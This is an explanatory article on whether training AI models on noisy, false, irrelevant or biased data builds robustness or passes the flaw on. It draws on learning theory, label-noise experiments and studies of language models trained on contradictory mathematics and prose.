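# Training AI on noisy, false or biased data: when exposure builds robustness and when it passes on the flaw

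## What would it mean for flawed data to make a learner more robust?

In machine learning, programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A spam filter learns from emails that users have marked as spam, and a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from a very large collection of text. These examples usually have flaws. Web pages go out of date, people misreport their illnesses, and some groups leave far more records than others. Developers mostly try to remove such flaws, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts collecting, cleaning and filtering data at the start of building a general-purpose AI system.

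An August 2018 essay on HackerNoon, a technology writing site, claimed that some flaws are useful because exposure to irrelevant, outdated or biased data lets an AI exploit noisy signals and "question the evidence". It compared the AI to a child whose parents teach her that 2 + 2 = 5, or that the Earth is flat. The essay argued that she will believe it for a while but can discover the error by exploring what would follow if it were true. It proposed that a "self-learning" AI do the same with a set of wrong calculations or with people's incorrect self-diagnoses.

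The intuition is plausible, and some psychologists find that children check more after hearing falsehoods. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) suggest a similar idea about language models in *From Evidence to Belief*. They found that two OpenAI models handled unreliable evidence badly, and speculated that the text used to train such models consists mostly of correct explanations, whereas people constantly encounter unreliable and conflicting situations. They did not train a model to test this.

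The essay's view conflicts with a much simpler rule, that a model reproduces its data. The essay itself concedes that biased information makes for a biased AI. Krestnikov (2026) notes in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that results from TruthfulQA, a test on which language models repeat common human falsehoods, fit a training method with no built-in preference for truth. "Flawed data" and "robust" each have several meanings, which need to be separated before deciding between the essay and the rule.

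### Kinds of flawed data

Irrelevant data has nothing to do with the task, like football scores in a dataset for training a model to read X-rays. Outdated data used to be correct, such as an encyclopaedia entry from 2000 that lists Pluto as the ninth planet.

False data can contain random or coherent errors, and Krestnikov produced both kinds by altering Wikipedia paragraphs. To create random errors, a program replaced each name with a random name of the same type, so France might become Brazil in one paragraph and Norway in the next. These mistakes follow no pattern that a learner could predict, and they tend to cancel out. To create coherent errors, Krestnikov applied one rule throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". These paragraphs are as false as the first set, but they agree with one another, so a reader who knew nothing else would have little reason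 to suspect them.

Biased data is skewed in one direction. The HackerNoon essay describes a phone app that let Boston residents report potholes. An AI trained on the reports predicted more potholes in upper-middle-income neighbourhoods, because people there used smartphones more and reported more. Every report could have been true, and checking them one at a time would never have revealed the bias, because it came from the reports that nobody sent.

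Real collections mix these kinds of error. If people who diagnose themselves each guess in their own way, their errors are close to random. If a television programme has persuaded thousands of them that tiredness means thyroid disease, their errors lean the same way, which is much worse for a learner. The essay's phrase "incorrectly self-reported diagnoses" covers both cases.

### How a model learns

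Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks: layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training consists of adjusting the weights whenever the model's output misses. What counts as a miss depends on the training target, the answer or text that training pushes the model to produce. For a language model, the quantity that training tries to lower is the loss:

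loss = −log P(target | input)

Here P is the probability that the model, with its current weights, gives to the target after reading the input. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. It does not depend on whether the target is true. Suppose the same sum appears in the training text nine times with the answer "42" and once with "32". The average loss is then lowest when the model gives 42 a probability of 0.9 and 32 a probability of 0.1. This is the precise sense in which a model reproduces its data, but it holds exactly only for a question that the model has met in those proportions, with nothing else to go on. The model's answers to new questions depend on what it learned from all the other examples, which leaves some room for the essay's hope that flawed data can make a learner more robust.

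Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in the text, using billions or trillions of examples. Every sentence in the collection is therefore a target, whether it is true or false. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts are scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Context is the text the model reads during use, such as a question or a search result. It can change the answer but not the weights.

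The essay's term "self-learning" applies to a system that improves by training on its own outputs, attempts or experience, as in reinforcement learning. It does not usefully describe a language model in pretraining, whose targets are other people's sentences. A self-learning system needs some way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and that takes an outside check, meaning information about what is true that does not come from the flawed data. Any calculator can supply this check for a file of wrong sums, but for a file of self-reported diagnoses somebody has to provide the laboratory results, however long the system explores the file.

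### Bad input and bad target

An error can appear on either side of the bar in the formula, and most of what follows depends on which side it is on. The question "What is 17 + 25?" can illustrate both cases. Someone who forgets to carry the one will answer 32.

| | What the model reads | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Clean example | What is 17 + 25? | 42 |
| Bad target | What is 17 + 25? | 32 |
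| Bad input | A classmate got 32 for 17 + 25. What is 17 + 25? | 42 |

With the bad target, training raises the probability of writing the wrong answer, 32. If all the targets in the set drop the carry in the same way, a single rule fits them, and a model that has learned the rule will answer 38 + 14 with 42 instead of 52, even though no example contained that sum. With the bad input, training raises the probability of writing the correct answer, 42, when the input contains a wrong suggestion. The model practises answering correctly despite the error, and nothing in the training pushes it towards 32.

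In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tried the bad-input version on competition mathematics. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, problems in which the solution already began with one wrong step, and the model had to continue from there. One such opening, from their test set, states the interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees. The fraction is upside down, so it gives 252 degrees for a heptagon, although the interior angles of a regular polygon are always less than 180 degrees. The model earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was exactly right and −1 otherwise, so it was penalized if copying the mistake led to a wrong answer.

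Some training text falls between the two cases of flawed input and flawed target. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models on school-style word problems whose solutions contained a wrong step, then an admission of the mistake, then the right step. They warned that a model trained to predict such text might learn to write the wrong steps. One remedy is masking, which leaves the wrong step out of the loss, so the model still receives it as input but is not trained to produce it.

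The models did not need it. Even when about half of the solution steps in their training data contained an inserted error, they mostly wrote correct solutions, corrected themselves when they made a rare mistake, and solved more problems than models trained on error-free data. This is probably not a counterexample to the distinction, because the training target was the whole passage, which ended in the right step. It also matters that every correction was reliable, since a program generated both the problems and the corrections. Few collections of real text include such reliable corrections.

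### Three things "robust" can mean

Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue in *Beyond generalization* that calling a machine-learning system robust is not very informative unless one specifies what should stay stable, under which changes, over what range, and how much deviation is acceptable. Three meanings of "robust" matter for flawed data.

A model may be robust because it reaches good accuracy despite bad training data, or because bad input during use does not throw it off. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, makes the same distinction in its classification of attacks on AI, between poisoning, which corrupts a model during training, and evasion, which alters the inputs of a finished model. The distinction applies equally to accidental errors. Robustness of one kind implies little about the other. A model with spotless training data may still be thrown off by bad input such as the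 classmate's 32.

The remaining reading, which "question the evidence" suggests, is that a robust learner revises its beliefs soundly. Stability alone is the wrong goal here, since a learner that never changed its answer would be perfectly stable. Kim and colleagues state the standard in terms of probability. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, P(H | E), the confidence in H once E is known, should be higher than P(H) if E supports H, lower if E counts against it, and equal if E is irrelevant. Stronger evidence should also move confidence further.

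Their measurements on the long-superseded GPT-3.5 Turbo show how much these readings can differ. On science questions, its average stated confidence was 0.85 without any evidence and 0.71 with a passage that belonged to a different question. Its accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. An irrelevant passage should have changed neither figure. Passages from an entirely different field did less damage than passages from the same one. When the passage contained the correct evidence plus contradictions of half its sentences, accuracy was 85%, against 84% with the correct evidence alone, so the model resisted the bad input very well. But its confidence didn't fall either, at 0.95 with the contradictions and 0.94 without them. One can defend this steady confidence, since a reader who knows which sentences to ignore has no reason to waver, but it is hard to describe it as questioning the evidence.

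A model could also score well against false claims by doubting everything, but it would then believe true claims less too. The ability worth having is discernment, which means telling true claims from false ones.

### Telling the outcomes apart

Training on flawed data can have three outcomes. In transmission, the learner reproduces the flaw in its own answers, like a model that has learned to drop the carry when adding. In tolerance, it performs nearly as well as it would have with clean data. In gain, it performs better than it would have with clean data alone. Only gain would show that the essay is right, and any claim of gain must specify what is being measured. A developer who puts toxic text into pretraining, for example, would have to show that the finished model behaves better in some measurable way.

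The same training can give different outcomes on different measures. Amjith and colleagues compared a model trained on problems with wrong openings to one trained on the same problems without them, for the same number of steps and under the same rewards. Both solved 41% of ordinary problems, which indicates tolerance. On problems with a wrong opening, the first model solved 24% and the second 19%, which would be a gain if the difference were replicated. They call the difference substantial, but with only 100 test problems it amounts to five problems, and the standard error on each score is about four points. They also claim that clean training made the model easier to mislead, but their evidence is a fall from 20% to 19%, which is one problem.

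To show that flawed data made a model more robust, a study has to compare it with a model trained on the same amount of clean data. Otherwise, the improvement might just come from more training. Ye and colleagues held the total amount of text constant. Because solutions that include errors and corrections are longer, the models with more errors in their data saw fewer problems. Those models still did better, so extra practice cannot explain the improvement.

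A fair test also has to look for harm. A model that had learned to reject the first step of every solution would do well on the problems with wrong openings, and the flaw would show only in its score on ordinary problems. For the self-reported diagnoses, the equivalent measure is how many correct reports the system has learned to reject.

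## How much wrong data can a learner absorb and still find the truth?

The share of wrong data that a learner can absorb depends mostly on whether the errors agree with one another. Each wrong training target pushes a model towards a wrong answer, but when many of them push in different directions, they nearly cancel out. Neural networks have learned to read handwritten digits when 89% of the labels were wrong at random, but an opponent who can choose the errors may need to corrupt less than 5% of the data to do real damage.

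### Why random errors cancel

Suppose 100 people answer the same yes-or-no question, and each has a 40% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. On average 60 will give the right answer, give or take 5, so the majority is wrong about 2% of the time. If each person has a 45% chance of being wrong, the majority of 100 is wrong about 13% of the time, and it takes about 400 people to bring this back to 2%.

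A learner usually gets one answer to each of many questions, rather than 100 answers to one question, and it pools them by looking for a rule that fits most of them. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) calculated how random errors affect such a learner. They imagined a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of past searches. Each result has the same probability η of being wrong, either because the search missed contraband or because someone hid it in an innocent traveller's luggage. The official considers a finite list of rules and chooses the one that fits the most results.

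A rule that misjudges a share d of travellers disagrees with a recorded result if the rule is wrong and the record right, or the other way round. This gives

disagreement rate = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The true rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with the records at rate η. Every other rule disagrees more often as long as η is below one half, but the noise shrinks the gap. The table compares the true rule with one that misjudges 20% of travellers.

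| Wrong records (η) | True rule disagrees | Bad rule disagrees | Gap in points | Data needed, 1/(1 − 2η)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 20 | 1 |
| 20% | 20% | 32% | 12 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 40% | 44% | 4 | 25 |
| 45% | 45% | 47% | 2 | 100 |
| 49% | 49% | 49.4% | 0.4 | 2,500 |

The data needed, shown in the last column, grows with the inverse square of the gap, because it takes about four times as many observations to tell two frequencies apart when they are half as far apart. The factors are approximate, partly because with perfectly clean data the official can take a shortcut and discard a rule at its first mistake. At a 50% error rate, the records are as uninformative as coin flips, so no amount of data will help.

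The official doesn't need to know η in advance. If fewer than half of the records are wrong, the lowest disagreement rate of any rule on the list is a good estimate of η. But Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable even for very simple kinds of rule, though they found an efficient method for one important class. Neural networks don't search through a list of rules, so researchers had to test experimentally whether they share this tolerance.

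### Ten classes and a hundred random labels

A learner can tolerate more random errors when there are more possible answers, because the errors are spread over more wrong labels. Suppose there are K classes and a label is wrong with probability α, with errors falling evenly on the other K − 1 classes. The right label then appears with probability 1 − α and each wrong one with probability α/(K − 1), so the right label is the most common as long as α is below (K − 1)/K. The limit is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that below this limit certain neural networks approach the best possible accuracy without any correction for the noise. The proof assumes that the amount of data grows without bound, so it doesn't establish how much data is enough.

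In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added up to 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. If a single image received all 101 labels, each of the ten digits would get about 10 of the random labels by chance. The correct digit would then have about 11 labels and every other digit about 10, so about 90 of the 101 labels, or 89%, would be wrong. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, still classified 91% of the test images correctly, while a perceptron, which has only a single layer, classified 40% correctly.

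Networks tolerated a smaller share of random labels on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a large network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every clean one. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the network had the right class among its top five guesses 70% of the time with five random labels for every clean one.

The loss function explains why the errors cancel. If α now stands for the number of random labels per clean one, and m for the number of classes, the average loss on an image is proportional to

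−log P(right class) − α × (average of log P over all m classes)

The second term comes from the random labels, and it is smallest when the network gives every digit the same probability. The random labels therefore make the network less certain without pulling it towards any particular wrong digit. With 100 random labels per clean one, the loss is lowest when the network gives the right digit a probability of 11/101, or 10.9%, and each other digit 9.9%. So the network can still pick the right digit nearly always, but the noise lowers its confidence in that digit to about 11%.

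The network adjusts its weights after each small batch of examples, and the random pushes from noise only roughly cancel out within a batch. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made training more tolerant of noise, as one would expect if the pushes average out better. Noisier data also required smaller adjustments at each step.

The result is easy to overstate because the experiment added random labels without removing any clean ones. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. Including the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 examples to 510,000, or about 23 times as many. The correct label's lead over each wrong label shrank from 1/11 of all labels to 1/51, so the inverse-square rule would predict about 21 times as many examples. This suggests that the rule is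 a decent guide, though the match may be partly luck because Angluin and Laird's theorem concerns a different kind of learner. Rolnick and colleagues also note that clean labels always work better than the same number of noisy ones, so the random labels did not improve learning, and tolerating them took far more data.

### Errors that gather in one place

People who label digits confuse 4 with 9 much more often than with 0. Rolnick and colleagues imitated this by making some wrong digits more likely than others, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. The network did about as well as with uniformly random noise until the most frequent wrong label was almost as common as the right one. Surprisingly, noise that favoured easily confused digits did slightly less harm than noise that favoured random ones.

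A learner can still find the right label as long as that label remains more common than any single wrong one. If every error in a class goes to the same wrong class, the wrong label becomes more common once noise passes 50%, however many other classes there are. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, give the general limit as s/(s + 1), where s is the number of wrong classes over which the errors spread evenly. With two wrong classes, the limit is two thirds.

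Even these limits are too optimistic if some inputs attract more errors than others. Oyen and colleagues trained a small network on artificial points on a plane, divided into up to ten classes. In the most harmful version, they concentrated the errors on clear-cut cases, far from the border between classes, and replaced the right label with that of the next most likely class. Accuracy fell significantly with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong, because wrong labels could outnumber right ones where they clustered.

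Angluin and Laird gave a small example of the same problem. Suppose there are two kinds of item, a and b, and the correct label for both is "yes". Kind a makes up 10% of the data and has 60% wrong labels, while kind b makes up 90% and has 48% wrong labels. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong, which is less than half. Yet the rule "yes for b, no for a" disagrees with only 47.2% of the labels, so a learner that minimises disagreements will choose it over the correct rule, and more data will only make that choice more certain.

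A low average error rate is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe. In a file of self-reported diagnoses, 95% of the reports could be correct even if most people with one rare illness reported the same wrong diagnosis. A system trained on the file would probably learn their mistake. Missing reports from some groups, as with the Boston potholes, can mislead a system in a similar way.

### Errors chosen to mislead

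Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered the worst case, in which an adversary replaces a fixed share of the examples with anything it likes. The adversary knows the true rule and can watch the learner's progress. They proved that a learner can keep its error rate below ε only if the malicious share is below ε/(1 + ε). That limit is 4.8% for a target error rate of 5%, and 9.1% for a target of 10%.

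The proof constructs two different truths that produce identical data. Imagine a spam filter that learns from a folder of spam and a folder of legitimate mail. Out of every 105 messages in the spam folder, 95 are lottery scams, 5 are parcel notices and 5 are bank alerts. Perhaps the parcel notices are spam and an attacker planted the bank alerts, or perhaps it is the other way round. The legitimate folder doesn't settle the question, because it has 95 newsletters and again 5 of each disputed kind. Whatever the filter decides about the disputed kinds, under one of these two explanations it misjudges 5 out of every 100 real spam messages or 5 out of every 100 legitimate ones. The attacker needs to plant only 5 of every 105 messages in each folder, or 4.8%. Collecting more messages wouldn't help, because they would arrive in the same proportions.

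With enough data, a learner can reach any desired accuracy despite 40% random errors. But with 5% malicious errors, no method can guarantee an error rate much below 5%, however much data it has. The learner also needs more data as the malicious error rate approaches the highest it can tolerate. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the distance to that limit, at least for a fixed accuracy.

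The bound describes a perfectly informed attacker, and errors on the web are rarely chosen to do the most harm. But errors that aren't malicious can also be hard to remove. Coherent errors, such as replacing every "France" with "Japan", don't cancel out either, and their effect on a language model depends on more than how many examples support each answer.

A small trusted sample can resolve the spam example. If an expert checks 60 genuine spam messages drawn at random, at least one has a 95% chance of being the disputed kind, which settles the question for the whole mailbox. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant generalised this idea in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017). They allowed the honest examples to be a minority and assumed nothing about the rest. If only a fifth of the data is honest, an attacker can invent four other populations that look just as consistent as the real one, and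 the learner can't tell from the data alone which is real. Under certain mathematical conditions, it can still produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. The length of the list is roughly proportional to one over the honest share. A few trusted examples are then enough to choose from the list.

In that set-up the untrusted data still produces the candidates, and the outside check only has to select among them. This seems the most realistic hope for the self-reported diagnoses. A clinic could test a few hundred randomly chosen patients and use the results to decide how to read a million reports. For a very rare illness, though, a few hundred tests might not include a single case.

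### Memorising the errors

A large network can memorise individual labels instead of following the majority. If it has enough weights and sees the same examples many times, it can reproduce every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. Its training loss is then very low, but its answers to new questions may get worse.

Models tend to memorise wrong labels late in training. According to Priebe and colleagues, Liu and colleagues observed in 2020 that correctly labelled examples dominate early training and that wrong labels take over later. This happens because an example's push on the model weakens as the model learns it. With the loss −log P, where P is the probability the model gives the target, the push on the target's score is proportional to 1 − P.

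Suppose 80 of 100 labels are right and 20 are wrong. At the start, all the examples influence the network about equally, and the 80 right ones share a pattern, so the network learns that pattern first. Suppose it then gives each right label a probability of 0.99 and each wrong one 0.01. If we measure an example's influence as one minus the probability of its label, the right labels have a combined influence of 80 × 0.01 = 0.8 and the wrong ones 20 × 0.99 = 19.8. From then on, most of the training goes into fitting the mistakes one by one.

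Developers can use this by stopping training early, or by distrusting examples whose loss is still high after the first rounds. However, correct but unusual examples also have a high loss at that point, so a filter that deletes high-loss examples may delete them along with the errors.

More recent experiments on language models suggest that fine-tuning falls well short of the theoretical limits. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested three older models on several tasks, including deciding whether a review is positive or negative. With two possible answers, the limit for random errors is 50%. Yet the accuracy of Qwen2-0.5B, a small model, fell from 94% with clean labels to 91% with 20% of the labels flipped, 82% with 30% and 58% with 40%, which is not much better than guessing. Llama-2-7B still scored 85% with 40% flipped. It also scored slightly higher with 30% wrong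 labels than with none, which probably isn't a real effect and suggests that individual runs vary by several points. The accuracy figures don't show whether the small model memorised the flipped labels or had too few examples for the correct labels to outvote the wrong ones.

When the labels were correct, typing and grammar errors in the reviews changed accuracy on this task by less than half a point for all three models. This fits the distinction between bad inputs and bad targets, but the typing errors changed only about one word in ten in each affected review, so a flipped label is also a much bigger change than a few typos.

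### Irrelevant text

Irrelevant data should do less harm than wrong answers, because it doesn't support any particular answer to the question. Rolnick and colleagues found that randomly labelled photographs from a different collection lowered accuracy only half as much as mislabelled photographs from the original one. Extra images of pure static didn't lower it at all.

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, ran a similar experiment on text. They pretrained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) on web pages mixed with random strings of tokens, the words and word fragments a language model processes. With 5% random tokens, the loss on clean text rose by 0.2%, and with 20% it rose by about 1%. They attribute the small increase to how little gibberish and real sentences overlap. A model that has read half an English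 sentence is in a situation that never occurs in the gibberish, so the gibberish has little influence on how it continues.

The models trained with noise even had a lower loss on Wikipedia and arXiv text than the clean one. With one model per noise level, this could be an accident of training, and it didn't lead to a clear advantage elsewhere. On four text-classification tasks, simple classifiers built on the models averaged 71.2% accuracy with no noise and 71.3% with 20% noise.

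In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) later found that noise can also effectively ruin a training run. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights and repeated each set-up 20 times with different random starting points. Some noisy runs diverged, meaning that the loss climbed and stayed high, but none of the clean runs did. The worst noise used only five different tokens, scattered through otherwise normal text. This is closer to some real junk than Ru and colleagues' noise, which drew on the entire vocabulary. A file of hash codes, for instance, is a long jumble of digits and a few letters.

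Deeper models were more fragile. One with 35 layers diverged in 3 out of 20 runs when only 5% of its tokens were noise. Which five tokens the noise contained made almost no difference, so the noise was disrupting the training process itself rather than teaching the models false content. Zhang and colleagues left out a common stabilising technique that limits extreme values inside the network, so a company's production run might well survive the same data. Still, even though the average harm is low, a developer who can afford only one very large run risks having that run diverge.

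Irrelevant text does more harm as a fine-tuning target, because it replaces an answer. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) fine-tuned small models on questions paired with answers to other questions. As the share of mismatched answers rose to 100%, accuracy fell gradually from about 80% to zero, which is roughly what random errors should cause. The models gave irrelevant answers nearly all the time only when every training answer was irrelevant.

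Answers written backwards had a far stronger effect. When only a quarter of the training answers were reversed, the models wrote nearly all their answers in reverse, according to the language model that graded them. If the models had simply followed the majority of their training examples, they would have written normally. Reversal may be easy to learn because it is one consistent rule that fits any answer, but that alone doesn't explain why the models adopted the less common pattern. The result needs replication before anyone builds on it.

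### When noise helps

The clearest case of gain comes from noise on the input side. Bishop showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995) that adding small random disturbances to a network's inputs, while leaving the targets correct, has nearly the same effect as penalising the network for being too sensitive to its inputs. For a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the effect is exact:

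average squared error with noise = squared error without noise + σ² × (sum of the squared weights)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise on each input. Suppose two thermometers always show the same temperature in the training data, and the model has to report it. The model could use weights of 0.5 and 0.5, or 50 and −49. Both pairs fit the training data perfectly. But if one thermometer is later off by a tenth of a degree, the first model is off by 0.05 degrees and the second by about 5. With noise of σ = 0.1 during training, the penalty is 0.005 for the first pair of weights and 49 for the second, so training favors the first.

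The noise rules out solutions that work only if the inputs are perfect, though it teaches the model nothing about temperature. This is useful if real inputs are imperfect and there is too little data to rule out those solutions otherwise. Too much noise will obscure the signal. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* may have found a small effect of this kind in question answering, where Qwen2-0.5B scored about 2 points higher after training on passages with typing or grammar errors than after training on clean ones. The other two models showed no consistent benefit.

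Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences would make language models more tolerant of noise in their pretraining text. A warm-up on completely random tokens made almost no difference, but one on sequences that look random but contain hidden patterns, generated by a thousand small untrained networks, helped a lot. With 15% noise in the pretraining text, a model with a billion weights needed 49% less natural text after the patterned warm-up to reach the same loss as a model without it. During pretraining, the warmed-up models also learned to give less attention to links between corrupted tokens. The models became more tolerant of noise by practicing finding structure rather than from exposure to noise alone, which casts doubt on the HackerNoon essay's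 idea that irrelevant data trains an AI to exploit noisy signals.

A learner can also become better than the people it learned from. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained chess models only on games between weak players. Models trained on players rated up to 1,000 reached about 1,500, a large difference in chess, when they consistently chose the move they gave the highest probability.

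Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move, while the rest split evenly among six different blunders, 10% for each. A model that copies these proportions also plays the best move 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely options, increases that share without further training. The model raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the model plays the best move 73% of the time, and at T = 0.25, 98%. It still gives some probability to the blunders it learned from the training data, but at low temperatures it almost always plays the best move, just as the digit network picked the right digit with 11 votes against 10.

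The model plays better than the players it learned from, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues did not test whether it also plays better than a model trained on the same games with the blunders corrected, and there is no reason to think that the blunders helped. The improvement depends on players making different mistakes. Models trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly surpass them, which the researchers attribute to a lack of diversity in the data. If most of the players in a position fall for the same trap, a low temperature makes the model fall for it almost every time.

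## Can a language model sort true from false when its training text disagrees?

Like the chess models, language models trained on contradictory text cope better with scattered mistakes than with shared ones. Training can favour true statements over false ones without labels showing which are true, but the clearest evidence for this involves false statements that are hard to predict. When a falsehood is consistent, models usually learn it about as readily as the truth. The version a model gives then depends on how often each one appears, its style, the kind of source it resembles and, for facts that have changed, whether the question mentions a date.

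### One right solution and one wrong one

The most direct test is in a single-author preprint by Krestnikov, which has already had a major revision. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing in the text marked which was which.

One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. In the random-error version, a program inserted a plausible error at one step, such as turning 6x + 15 − 4x into 2x + 11. In the coherent version, the solutions to all problems of one type broke the same rule. For example, the 3 might multiply only the first term in the bracket, which gives 2x + 5.

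To see which solutions training had favoured, Krestnikov listed every false solution that the program could have produced for a problem. The next step was to read off the probability that the model gave to each of them and to the correct one, and to calculate

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P over all possible false solutions)

Half of the solutions in the training text are correct, so a model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. A score clearly above 50% means that training favoured the correct solutions more than their frequency alone would explain.

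With random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. With coherent errors, it was between 43.5% and 48.8% across four model sizes. These figures are below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models usually give shorter text a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%, so the models had learned the false rule about as well as the true one.

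A likely reason is that correct solutions all follow the same rules, so learning from one helps the model predict the others. A random error doesn't help it predict other solutions, but a consistent false rule helps it predict every solution that follows that rule, just as a true rule does.

Krestnikov found the same thing with ordinary prose. Models trained on Wikipedia paragraphs with and without the consistent name swaps gave the true paragraph the higher probability in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

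### Why comparing pairs exaggerates the effect

Researchers often use a simpler test that pairs the correct solution with one wrong solution and counts how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. With random errors, this test makes the same models look much better.

| Weights in the model | Correct solution's share of probability | Pairs in which the correct solution wins |
|---|---|---|
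| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 72% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87% |

Suppose a problem has eight possible wrong answers, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 50%. It splits the other 50% evenly among the wrong answers, so each gets 6.25%. The model then scores 100% on the pairwise test, because the correct answer is more probable than any single wrong one. Yet the correct answer's share of the probability is exactly 50%, and the model has only copied the frequencies in its training text.

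A model that can't do the algebra spreads its probability over many wrong answers whatever it was trained on, so the smaller models' low shares don't mean that they favoured false answers. In a related experiment, Krestnikov trained models on text with no false solutions, where the share should have been 100%. It was 99.7% with 86 million weights but only 64.1% with 3.5 million. Low shares could therefore hide a weak tendency towards the truth in the small models. On a second corpus, in which each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, the share was already 57.6% at 12 million weights.

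The pairwise test still measures something useful, because a user normally sees one answer rather than the whole distribution. Spreading probability across many different wrong answers helps make the right one the most probable, as it did for the network that read digits. When the 86-million-weight models wrote their own solutions, choosing the most probable character at each step, they solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones. That difference matters in practice, but it isn't evidence that the models had developed a bias toward true answers.

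Krestnikov withdrew three claims because of the new measure. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store it, so a model's loss also measures compression. The first version of the paper, *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, argued from this that the advantage of truth grows as the false system becomes harder to compress. It reported that the pairwise score rose from 46.6% with one false rule per type of problem to 88.3% with ten competing ones. But ten rules also produce more wrong answers, so each gets a smaller share, and the correct solution's own share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. Krestnikov also withdrew the claim that models prefer coherent errors to the truth, a result caused by length, and the claim that they prefer truth to random errors at every model size.

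One coherent false rule did lose ground to the truth. In a separate series of experiments, the false rule relied on 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored constants. The compression argument implies that the correct answer's share should rise with the number of constants, but at 86 million weights it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. The simplest rule, with one constant, did worst against the truth at all four model sizes. Nobody has explained why. Consistency therefore doesn't guarantee that a falsehood will survive, although it did in all the other coherent conditions.

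### Errors that follow a pattern

If compression doesn't explain the results, the predictability of the wrong answers might. Krestnikov tested this on larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, by changing only how the program chose the wrong answer. In the easiest version, the program added an offset to the true product, based on the last digit of one of the numbers. If a final 4 means adding 3, then 14 × 6 becomes 87 instead of 84, and 24 × 5 becomes 123 instead of 120. A model can learn this pattern from examples. In harder versions, the offset depended on two or three digits, or the choice of wrong answer depended on all the numbers in the problem. Krestnikov tested the models on problems that were not in their training text.

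| How the program chose the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation on all the numbers, which no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By two or three digits, which the models partly learned | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one digit, which the models learned best | 43.1–44.7% |
| One false rule throughout | 49.3–50.7% |

At 474 million weights, the share fell from 54.9% with random errors, about 5 points above the frequency of correct answers, to 43.4% with the one-digit pattern, about 7 points below it. Errors that followed a deterministic rule too complicated to learn had the same effect as random errors. This suggests that a model is less likely to reproduce errors it can't predict, whether or not they follow a rule.

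The drop below 50% is harder to interpret. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer only with the wrong answer that the one-digit pattern selects, the correct answer still had about 65% of the probability at that size. The rest of the lost share went to other wrong answers, so the pattern may have made the models' arithmetic predictions less certain instead of teaching them the false system. The two sets of training text also contained different problems. A model of similar size with an older design reached only 51.2% with random errors, so the tendency to favor correct answers may depend partly on the architecture.

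Predictable errors are a problem in self-reported diagnoses. If people over 60 tend to mistake one illness for another, and younger people make a different mistake, the errors are diverse overall but easy to predict from age. A system that can see the patients' ages could learn the pattern of mistakes along with the illnesses.

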